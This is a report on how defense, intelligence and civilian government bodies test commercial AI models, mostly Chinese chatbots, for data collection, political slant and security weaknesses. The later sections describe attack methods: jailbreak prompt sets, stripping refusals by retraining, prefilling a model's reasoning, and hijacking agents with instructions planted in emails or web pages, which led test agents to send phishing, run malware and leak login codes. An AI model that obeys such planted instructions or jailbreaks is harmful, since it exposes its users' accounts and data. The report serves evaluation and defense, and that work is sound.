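# Defense and intelligence bodies as independent evaluators of commercial AI models

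## What it means to test an AI model without its developer's help

Developers, the companies that build and release AI models, run most of the tests on those models. Outside bodies also test them, including signals intelligence agencies, foreign intelligence services and military technology offices. Much of this outside testing happens by agreement, with the developer supplying the model and sometimes people to help. The rest is testing without cooperation, in which an agency opens an account or downloads the model as any customer could, without asking the developer for anything.

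An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it will do, or how well it is protected. Suppose a town library wants a chatbot that recommends books and keeps borrowing records private. To measure what the model can do, an evaluator writes 300 questions about books, each with a known answer, and counts how many the chatbot gets right. To measure what it will do, the evaluator asks in 50 plain ways what a neighbor has borrowed and counts the refusals.

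Red-teaming tests the same rule by trying to get the model to break it, as a nosy neighbor might. The red-teamer claims to be the librarian, says the books are overdue, asks for only the first letter of each title, and keeps trying until something works. One success proves that the model can be made to break the rule. A week of failed attempts is only weak evidence that the rule holds, since the next person may be better at it.

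The evaluator also has to find out what the product does with users' data, which can't be learned from the chatbot's answers. This requires recording the traffic that the app sends from a phone, checking which permissions it requests, and reading the privacy policy.

A finding of one of these kinds does not support conclusions about the others. A model is a file of trained numbers, called weights, that turns text into more text. A product is that model plus the app, servers, filters and logs around it. If the library's app sends readers' questions abroad, that is a fact about the app, since a copy of the same model on a disconnected computer in the library's basement sends nothing. Refusals can also hide ability. A model that declines 45 of 50 hacking exercises can score at most five, and the score alone does not show whether it was able to do the other 45.

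### Forms of access

What an evaluator can learn depends on its access to the model, which can range from a public phone app to a copy on a classified network.

| Form of access | What an evaluator can measure | Who can take the access away |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | Answers as ordinary users get them, the app's filters, and where it sends data | The developer, by closing the account or blocking a country |
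| API account (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests) | Answers to thousands of scripted questions; ability and refusals, but not the app's handling of data | The developer, under its terms of service |
| Published weights on a third party's servers | The model's answers without the developer's app around it | The hosting company |
| Downloaded weights | The model's internal workings, and its behavior after retraining that strips out refusals | In practice nobody, once the download is complete |
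| A version from the developer with safeguards removed | What the model can do when it does not refuse | The developer, within the limits of any agreement |
| A copy inside a classified network | Performance on secret data and secret tasks | The agency, and for a closed model also the developer or its contractor |

Researchers also classify access by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and reads answers. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and white-box access includes the weights and the activity inside the network. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that black-box results rarely justify high confidence, because no sample of questions can cover everything a person might type and the score depends on the evaluator's skill at eliciting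 an ability. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries, a run of 100 tries will miss it about 99 percent of the time. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can estimate the risk of that answer far more directly.

Outsiders mostly have only shallow access to closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to black-box API queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power has white-box access without asking. Testing without the developer's cooperation can therefore go deepest on open-weight models, and many of the strongest of these are Chinese. That probably explains part of the pattern in the public record, independently of politics.

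When a third party hosts a model, a poor score may be the host's doing, because the host may compress the model to save money or add its own filters. A downloaded copy avoids this problem and stays the same between tests. The developer of a closed model can change the system behind an app at any time, so an evaluator may be unable to reproduce its earlier results.

Removing a model's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from giving harmful help) lets an evaluator see abilities they would otherwise hide. An evaluator can try to do this itself if the model's weights are open, but it needs the developer's help if the model is closed. According to NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US government's civilian testers models with reduced or removed safeguards.

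Classified copies make it harder to say who can withdraw access. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that "access" for an intelligence agency could mean a company-controlled service, a version inside a government environment, or an arrangement for security testing. It also reports that parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during an export control dispute between the company and the Trump administration, in which the NSA was not involved. Developers have lost some control too. According to Chen (2026), in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars companies from altering models in military use without prior approval.

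An agency could learn much more with the developer's help, but asking for it reveals who is testing and when, and the developer could then supply a version that differs from the one customers use. An evaluator with an ordinary account chooses which model to test and tests the version the public gets. However, it must wait for the model's release, and it can't test a closed model as deeply because it has to work around the refusals.

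### Who does the testing

The NSA is the US military's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Its AI Security Center works on the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems and among defense contractors, according to the agency's page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, and the center changed its name to match. The center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, whose future was unclear when Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, described a restructuring that gives AI its own division.

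The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is on the buying side. Its *Organization* page says its task is to speed up the military's adoption of data, analytics and AI. It has also sponsored pilot tests, including a benchmarking project with the contractor Scale AI that began in February 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* criticizes such pilots as too ad hoc and dependent on vendors, and urges the Pentagon to lead its own tests and red-teaming before it buys.

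The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are civilian bodies. CAISI, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). UK AISI is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. Both do security work, though neither belongs to the armed forces or an intelligence service. CAISI's current mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and possible backdoors in adversaries' systems, and names the Defense Department and the intelligence community among the center's partners.

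GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency, the nearest counterpart to the NSA. The intelligence services of Taiwan and Estonia have both tested Chinese chatbots and published their findings. Some evaluators are nonprofits outside government, such as METR, a research group that measures how long and difficult a task AI models can complete. Some METR staff have employee-like access at Anthropic.

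### The American division of labor in 2024

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued NSM-25, a memorandum that set out which US agencies would test AI models for which dangers, adding detail to the broader AI safety tasks in Executive Order 14110. It made the Commerce Department the main contact for developers, acting through the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The institute would lead unclassified testing before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their own. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether misusing a model could accelerate offensive hacking.

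The Energy Department was responsible for nuclear and radiological risk, with the same deadline. Its instructions were the most concrete. It had to set up secure ways to move proprietary and open-weight models into its facilities, then test them as received and, where appropriate, after retraining that might make them more capable. Agencies had to send the institute their results within 30 days, as far as classification allowed.

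All of this safety testing, including the classified part, was voluntary for developers. The institute's first assignment was to test at least two models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation." The memorandum also separated safety testing from testing for purchase. An agency that wanted a model for national security work had to judge its suitability without the institute.

President Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), three days before signing NSPM-11 Trump had signed the order now numbered 14409, which sets up voluntary testing of models' hacking ability and lets the NSA's director decide which models qualify. Part of the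 old split survives, since CAISI's mission statement still gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations. In October 2026, its staff and the NSA's center issued joint guidance, announced by the NSA (2026), on handling AI agents that get out of control during tests.

### Four parts of independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators use their own judgment about methods and findings and report without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. It adds two practical conditions, the capacity to run and repeat tests and the means to keep evaluating over time. The organizations above differ widely, so it is useful to consider four aspects of their independence separately: access that the developer cannot withdraw, funding that does not come from the developer, freedom to publish, and having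 no stake in the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly treats access, publication, funding and political conflicts as separate design problems.

A body can have one of these without the others, and CAISI is the clearest case. The government funds it with $10 million a year, and it is one of the few outsiders that see unreleased models with their safeguards off. Yet it has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of its senior officials there outright. Critics fear that political pressure or deference to the industry could mute its findings.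 Others think closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. Its British counterpart has about eight times its budget. Apart from its White House ties, CAISI has a stake in how American models compare with foreign ones, because its mission includes securing US dominance of international standards.

The Taiwanese and Estonian services, by contrast, need no Chinese developer's money or permission to test a public app and publish what they find. But each works for a government that regards China as a security concern, so each has an interest in the results. That does not make a finding false, and a skeptic with a phone can check whether an app sends data to a certain server. Such an interest affects earlier decisions about which apps to test and which comparisons to leave out. The CDAO has an interest in favorable results, because it exists to speed up adoption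 and a bad test result slows adoption down. It pays developers and takes no money from them.

It can also be hard to tell whether an evaluator's resources are its own. Adan and colleagues, who scored twelve African evaluation projects, counted a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasted, but credits from a computing provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. Projects that designed their own tests but relied on infrastructure they did not control were rated partially independent at most. Kenya's AI Safety Institute was in a similar position in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents. Its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model.

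*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the evaluator and developer agree by contract on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer is less able to restrict access if the findings are awkward. It also proposes that evaluators disclose financial and personal conflicts of interest, as auditing firms must. Such terms help evaluators who test by agreement, but an agency testing without the developer's cooperation has only the ordinary terms of service or a model license.

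### What the public record shows

Most known tests done without a developer's cooperation have been of foreign models. Besides the Taiwanese and Estonian work, they include CAISI's assessments of Chinese open-weight models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro, which appears in a NIST list of recent work, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Known US government tests of American models rest mostly on agreements with developers. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some on models not yet released, and had just signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The program that the NSA helps to run is also voluntary, and it excludes open-weight models. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that his agency wants access to "all the models," but he was describing conversations with developers.

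The evidence is too thin to conclude that uncooperative testing is increasing. Only a handful of cases have been published, there is no count of the total, and the only documented growth is in agreements with developers.

Classified work may differ. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to release key documents about the framework despite a settlement in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA uses or whether any developer has given it an unreleased one. If the agency also tests American models through ordinary customer accounts, the public would have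 no obvious way to know.

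## How Taiwan's and Estonia's intelligence services tested Chinese chatbots

On November 16, 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's top intelligence agency, warned the public about five Chinese chatbots it had inspected: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. In February 2026, Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service published an account of its conversations with DeepSeek. Neither service reported receiving help from the chatbots' developers.

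In February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service accused DeepSeek of collecting too much personal data and urged government agencies to take precautions, according to Interaksyon's *South Korea spy agency says DeepSeek ‘excessively’ collects personal data* (2025). The agency also found that DeepSeek answered sensitive questions differently depending on the language. For example, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIS*, DeepSeek described kimchi in Korean as a food full of Korean culture and history, but in Chinese as something that did not originate in Korea. The later Taiwanese and Estonian tests deal with the same two concerns, data collection and slanted answers.

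### Taiwan's inspection of five apps

The bureau cited the National Intelligence Services Act as its legal basis, according to the Taipei Times. It reviewed foreign cybersecurity reports and intelligence, then inspected the chatbots together with the Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau and the police's Criminal Investigation Bureau. Half of the work concerned the apps' security and half the text they generate.

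For the security half, the inspectors used a civilian checklist from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, version 4.0 of the Basic Information Security Testing Standard for Mobile Applications. They judged each app on 15 indicators in five categories: collection of personal data, excessive use of permissions, transmission and sharing of data, extraction of system information, and access to biometric data. All five apps asked for the user's location, collected screenshots and device parameters, and forced users to accept unreasonable privacy terms, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025).

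In July 2025 the bureau had judged five Chinese apps that were not chatbots on 15 indicators in the same five categories. The Taipei Times (2025) reported those results, which appear below beside the chatbots'.

| App | Type | Indicators violated, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu (RedNote) | Social media | 15 |
| Douyin | Short video | 13 |
| Weibo | Social media | 13 |
| Tongyi | Chatbot | 11 |
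| Doubao | Chatbot | 10 |
| Yuanbao | Chatbot | 10 |
| WeChat | Messaging and social media | 10 |
| Yiyan | Chatbot | 9 |
| Baidu Cloud | File storage | 9 |
| DeepSeek | Chatbot | 8 |

DeepSeek had the fewest violations of the ten apps, although it was the only one of the five chatbots that Taiwan had already banned from government devices. The counts are a crude measure of danger because every indicator has the same weight, so unreasonable privacy terms count as much as collecting screenshots. There is no sign that the inspectors ran the same checks on an American or European chatbot, and many ordinary apps ask for a user's location. The counts therefore show that the Chinese apps fall short of Taiwan's standard, but not that they are worse than ChatGPT's app.

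### What an app test leaves out

These counts describe the apps and give almost no information about the models' weights, which is why the same checklist works on a chatbot and on a video service. Tongyi's 11 violations don't apply to the Qwen models that Alibaba publishes for download. An app could also pass all 15 checks and still generate answers stating that Beijing governs Taiwan.

Taiwan's civilian cybersecurity institute, the National Institute of Cyber Security, tested a downloaded DeepSeek model with 500 prompts designed to get around its safety rules. The institute reported in *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告* that the model's resistance was weak.

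In the second half of the bureau's inspection, the inspectors used ten indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center to judge what the chatbots wrote. The answers, which anyone with a phone can check, tended to follow Beijing's position on the South China Sea and on relations between China and Taiwan. The chatbots called Taiwan "a province of China" and avoided words such as "democracy" and "human rights," as well as any mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

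Two other findings are harder to assess. The bureau warned that the chatbots could easily generate inflammatory or defamatory text, which is a common failing, and again there is no reported comparison with other countries' chatbots. It also warned that in certain circumstances they could launch remote code execution, an attack that runs commands on someone else's computer. This could mean that the chatbots will write working attack code, or that the software around them has a flaw that lets an attacker run such code. The two problems need different remedies, and the news accounts don't make clear which one the inspectors found. The accounts give each chatbot's scores on the app checks but not on the ten content indicators.

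The bureau concluded from the answers that the models' "data systems" are subject to Chinese political censorship. That is very likely true, but the answers alone can't show where the censorship happens. The developer may have selected the training data, trained the finished model to avoid certain subjects, or added a filter to the app, and only the filter is absent when someone downloads the weights.

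### What Taiwan's government did next

The inspection's effect on policy is difficult to separate from what Taiwan was already doing. Long before the inspection, the Ministry of Digital Affairs had told agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to restrict DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. On the day the bureau published its findings, the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles policy toward China, said the government would continue to restrict Chinese software and hardware in the public sector, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Three days later, President Lai Ching-te repeated the warning about privacy terms and data collection, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan identifies Chinese AI cybersecurity threats* (2025).

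Isabel Hou, the deputy minister of digital affairs, then told legislators that all government agencies were prohibited from using Chinese AI apps, according to another Taipei Times report. That conflicts with Focus Taiwan's account that the public sector had banned only DeepSeek. Either the ban widened after the inspection or Hou was describing older limits on Chinese products. The council's use of the word "continue" makes the second explanation more likely. When a legislator asked whether Taiwan would ban the models outright, Hou called this "an option to be considered within the scope of legal authority" and said the ministry would keep warning the public and businesses in the meantime.

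Pressure for a wider ban continued in January 2026, when the Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology Research Institute, a government-backed think tank, urged Taiwan and its democratic allies to ban Chinese-funded AI models and to forbid AI services from sending customers' data to China, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The data rule addresses how apps handle data. A ban on the models would also cover companies that run downloaded weights without sending data anywhere, so it needs a different justification, such as slanted answers or weak safeguards.

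### Estonia's questions to DeepSeek

*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a chapter of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's public yearly report *International Security and Estonia 2026*, describes how the service tested DeepSeek. The service asked the chatbot about subjects that matter to Estonia, in English and Chinese, and compared some of its answers with those of unnamed Western AI systems. It found that DeepSeek was fairly neutral about older events, such as the restoration of Estonian independence in 1991 and the 2007 Bronze Night riots in Tallinn over the removal of a Soviet war memorial. It also found that the answers became more evasive and ideological as the questions approached the present.

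One question concerned Lu Shaye, who as China's ambassador to France said on French television in 2023 that former Soviet republics have no effective status under international law. DeepSeek avoided his remarks in both languages and often replied that it could not answer. One Chinese-language reply claimed that Lu's remarks had been misunderstood, without saying which remarks or who had misunderstood them. The Western systems summarized the interview and the Baltic states' reactions.

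The service also asked about Estonia's withdrawal from the 16+1, China's forum with central and eastern European countries. DeepSeek explained the reasons in English but gave none in Chinese. When the service asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticized China, DeepSeek described a mutually beneficial relationship and mentioned no criticism, while Western systems gave recent examples. These are the best parts of the test because each concerns a public event that a complete answer would have to include, and for two of them the service could compare DeepSeek's answers with those of other systems.

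In the chapter, the service says that about 80 percent of DeepSeek's answer on Russia's attack on Ukraine consisted of official Chinese talking points, although the question had not mentioned China. The service paraphrases the answer instead of printing it and doesn't explain whether it counted words, sentences or topics, so nobody else can check the figure.

It does print the answer about Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in 2022. About 30 percent of the answer's words describe China's position. The rest vaguely describes the civilian casualties, the international condemnation and the investigations by Ukraine, the United Nations and the International Criminal Court, without saying who was responsible. When the service asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, DeepSeek replied that it could not answer. The printed answer confirms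 that DeepSeek inserts China's view unprompted, but that view takes up less of the text than the 80 percent figure might suggest.

In an answer about the Donbas region, DeepSeek wrote "we believe" before setting out Chinese policy. The service takes this as clear proof that DeepSeek copies its answers from the statements of Chinese state institutions. The wording may well come from there, but a model trained on thousands of foreign ministry transcripts could also write "we" without anyone inserting a statement, and the service does not print an official text that matches the reply.

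### Missing details and weak evidence

The published chapter doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the Estonian test. The service leaves out the full list of questions, the version of DeepSeek, the number of times it asked each question and its criteria for judging the answers. It also doesn't say whether it used the app, the website or a downloaded copy. Its use of "often" suggests that it asked some questions more than once, but the word could mean six times out of ten or nineteen out of twenty.

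Evaluators can report the model version, number of queries and test conditions in little space. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a civilian research group that compared four chatbots on the war in Ukraine, reported that it tested DeepSeek V3.2 and ran 60 queries in each of five languages. Russia Matters reported that it asked five chatbots the same nine questions on July 21, 2026, through unpaid accounts and in less than two hours.

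Test results can depend heavily on the model's version. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues found almost no official Chinese slant in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but DeepSeek-R1-0528 had one of the strongest they saw. A finding about "DeepSeek" that gives no version number may be accurate for the version tested but wrong for the one a company downloads a month later.

The Estonian service also relies on DeepSeek's description of itself, according to which the chatbot follows strict guidelines on safety, neutrality and harm, and avoids discussions that may endanger national or international security. The service concludes that with such rules "virtually any field can be censored." But a chatbot generates a description of its own rules by predicting plausible text, so the description may reflect its developer's instructions or what its training data contains about chatbots in general.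 A Western chatbot might well produce a similar description.

A model's description of itself can be misleading. Colville and colleagues tested a model that Abeja, a Japanese company, had built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When they asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it wrote in one reply that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. This description apparently came from Qwen2.5.

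Some of the service's other claims cannot be tested by questioning a chatbot. The service says that every question put to DeepSeek helps train Chinese AI, but whether this is true depends on what the company does with its records. The service also asked DeepSeek whether Chinese technology is safe and received official-sounding assurances. These answers show that DeepSeek is a poor source on Chinese hacking, but not whether the technology is safe.

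### A Swedish-funded study of models and products

Colville and colleagues wrote *Guided Intelligence* for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence operations, funded the report. Colville and colleagues state that they are responsible for its content and conclusions, so its findings are not the Swedish government's. The Taiwanese and Estonian findings, by contrast, come from the governments themselves.

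The researchers tested models from ten companies, some of them Chinese and others that had built on Chinese models. None of the models was completely free of "information guidance", the study's term for the Communist Party's practice of steering public opinion by choosing what people hear. "Completely free" is a demanding standard, and the study is qualitative, so it doesn't give a rate for each model. It discloses much more about how the testing worked than the Estonian chapter does. The researchers opened a new chat for each question so that earlier exchanges couldn't influence the answer. They advise keeping the randomness settings constant and staying with one hosting company. They asked a question three times if they had reasonable doubt about the first answer. This rule saves work, but it makes them less likely to retest answers that fit their expectations.

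Their test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows that the difference between a model and a product affects content as well as privacy. They put the same questions to the published model, without internet access, and to the chatbot on Kimi's international website, which can search the web. The published model stayed close to the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The chatbot gave balanced answers to some of these questions, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch. In other cases it started to answer from foreign sources, then stopped and showed a refusal. The authors think web access probably explains the balanced answers. The refusals seem to fit a filter that Moonshot had registered with Chinese regulators.

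An evaluator who had used only the website would have rated the underlying model too favorably on some questions and blamed it for the filter's refusals on others. The Estonian test has the same uncertainty, because DeepSeek's refusal to discuss crimes in Bucha could come from its weights or from a filter on its website. Colville and colleagues note that DeepSeek's own service often declines sensitive questions, while a copy running elsewhere gives an answer closer to the official line. An ordinary user in Tallinn gets a bad answer either way, but the distinction matters to a company that builds its own chatbot on DeepSeek, which avoids the website's filter but not the slant in the weights.

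Moving the model to another computer is not enough to remove that slant. Abeja designs its models to work offline in places such as factories, which keeps data in the building but doesn't change the model's answers about Xinjiang. NurAI, a chatbot for Muslim users that the Malaysian company Zetrix built on DeepSeek's V3 model, gave balanced information when the researchers asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country." When they typed "it's own country," it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. If an apostrophe can change the answer this much, running one wording once is a poor basis for any conclusion, good or bad.

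The study also gives evidence for the Taiwanese bureau's claim about political control. A company must register a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the Chinese public, and must submit its red-teaming questions, its guidelines for vetting training data and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. These requirements are better evidence of state control than chatbot answers are, though they do not explain each answer.

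The researchers also tried to uncover the models' hidden instructions. They wrote the opening of a Qwen3 model's private reasoning, in which it began to recall what its training had taught it to write about China, and let the model continue. It produced a list of rules about staying positive and avoiding criticism. Because the opening presupposed that such rules existed, the model may have invented them, as a chatbot may when asked about itself. But Sarah Cook, who compared the European studies for the policy institute CEPA, notes that the model's instructions for the United States, Kenya and Belgium called for neutrality and objectivity instead. This contrast suggests that the model does treat China differently, even if the exact wording of its rules is invented.

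### Policy Genome's audit in three languages

Policy Genome, a nonprofit project, published an EU-funded audit in January 2026. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, its founder, Samokhodskyi (2026), describes putting seven questions about Russian disinformation, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian, to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice, from the Russian company Yandex. DeepSeek was entirely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but 29 percent of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin terms, such as "coup" for Ukraine's Maidan revolution. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that another 14 percent of the Russian answers contained misleading facts, and says only that most of the English and Ukrainian answers were fully or partially accurate.

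The audit had only seven questions, so 29 percent is two answers and 14 percent is one. One more bad answer would have raised the first figure to 43 percent. The audit is therefore decent evidence that DeepSeek can change its account of the war depending on the language, but poor evidence of how often it does so. The South Korean and Estonian findings also show that its answers can change with the language.

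The audit also tested Western models by the same method as a baseline. They answered 86 to 95 percent of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright, but in 5 to 19 percent of cases they treated an established fact as a matter of opinion. One replied that who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective." An evaluator who tested only DeepSeek might have wrongly concluded that some of its vagueness was specific to Chinese models.

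The clearest evidence of censorship in the audit concerns Alice. Samokhodskyi recorded a video in which it generated a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre and then replaced it with a refusal. The video establishes that some kind of filter blocked the answer after the model produced it, but not who ordered the filter or why. Samokhodskyi calls the blocking deliberate, although the method page of his *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* disclaims any attempt "to prove intent or infer causality."

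DeepSeek's English answers about the war passed the audit, while its answers on Bucha failed the Estonian service's test, because the two tests measured different things. Samokhodskyi asked whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre and checked the answer for Kremlin falsehoods. The Estonian service asked what had happened and objected to vagueness and Chinese talking points. An answer can avoid Russian propaganda and still be evasive about Russian guilt. The Estonian service reports no questions in Russian, which is the first language of more than a quarter of Estonia's population and the language in which DeepSeek did worst in the audit.

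### What the intelligence services added

Neither service seems to have needed secret information to produce what it published. Taiwan's bureau reviewed intelligence beforehand, but its app checklist came from the digital ministry and its content indicators from the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center, which Hou said had run its own tests. A security company with a few phones could repeat the first half of Taiwan's inspection. Estonia's service needed only staff who read Chinese and access to some chatbots.

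The Estonian service chose good questions. Researchers in Washington or London would probably not think to ask about Lu Shaye's interview or the 16+1, and the answers show that DeepSeek's omissions extend well beyond Tiananmen and Taiwan. But a newspaper or university in Tallinn knows the region equally well. The services' main advantage was that people listened to them. Taiwan's president took up his bureau's warning within three days, and legislators questioned a deputy minister about it.

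That authority also makes the missing methods a bigger problem. Samokhodskyi published his data, his method and the facts he judged the answers against, so a critic can rescore all seven questions. Readers of the Estonian chapter have to take most of the answers on trust from a service whose job is to warn about foreign threats.

An intelligence service might be able to find out what happens to users' data after it reaches China, which outsiders can't easily do. The Taiwanese bureau instead relied on published law, arguing that China's intelligence and cybersecurity laws oblige companies to hand over data to the authorities. Neither service published a case in which Chinese officials had obtained a chatbot user's conversations, though they may know of one and be protecting a source. The closest public finding came from South Korea's data protection authority, a civilian regulator, which concluded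 in April 2025 that DeepSeek had transferred users' information and prompts without permission while its app was available in the country, according to Lee and Yim (2025), in *S. Korea*.

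## How US and UK government institutes tested Chinese models

CAISI usually downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, so it can tell a model's own refusals from the work of a filter around it, which Estonia's intelligence service couldn't do when it tested DeepSeek's model. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, also describe their methods in far more detail than the Estonian and Taiwanese services did, so outsiders can see where their results are strong or weak.

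### The DeepSeek report of 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025 the center published a report on DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the report compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), some public and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. It ran the DeepSeek weights locally instead of using the company's API, according to Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

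DeepSeek's models did especially badly on tests of agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as an email account. CAISI defines hijacking as planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that it does something harmful. In a simulated environment, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow the planted instructions. In one test, Ticong reported, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the US models.

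CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, on the models. When it used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models had echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models. V3.1 matched such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the US models. The factor of four therefore fits its Chinese answers but overstates the gap in English. CAISI ran the weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the slant it found in these models, a possibility that the Taiwanese and Estonian tests left open.

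GPT-5 mini matched the best DeepSeek model's results at a 35 percent lower cost on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek charged less per unit of text, but its models needed more retries and steps to finish a job.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted." The data don't fully support the first claim. GPT-5 beat V3.1 by 74 percent to 40 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. But on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, V3.1 scored 55 percent, while gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, scored 43.

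### Criticism of the report

Hartford called the report a political "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford builds models that don't refuse requests and so has a stake in how governments treat open-weight models, but several of the objections are technical and deserve an answer.

Outsiders cannot check results from private benchmarks. Evaluators keep the tasks private so that they stay out of developers' training data, because a model that has already seen the questions can get a high score that is poor evidence of its ability.

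Hartford also accused CAISI of conflating the privacy risks of DeepSeek's app with the risks of its downloadable weights. CAISI's report presented no evidence of a backdoor or hidden spyware in the weights. But the objection doesn't refute the hijacking results, because an agent running on an office computer with access to company email can still follow a planted instruction to send login codes to an attacker.

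CAISI's comparison included an open-weight American model, gpt-oss, so the complaint that it compared DeepSeek with no other open models is mistaken. Still, one such model is limited evidence for deciding whether weak resistance to jailbreaks is specific to Chinese models or common to open models in general. NIST's summary gives a single combined figure for the US models, which hides any difference between gpt-oss and the closed ones. Hartford is also right that CAISI looked only for Chinese government narratives, so a low score on that test does not show that an American model is politically neutral.

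CAISI doesn't appear to have replied publicly, but its later reports address some of the criticism, and several of their findings favor Chinese models.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that Colville and colleagues had found close to Beijing's line on several subjects. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. These rates can't be compared with DeepSeek's in the September report because CAISI had since expanded its list of questions.

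The center described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but the gains were uneven. The two models tied on Cybench, while Kimi led by 14 points on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark. Kimi also beat every American model in the comparison on one of the two mathematics benchmarks. Few people were using Kimi. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

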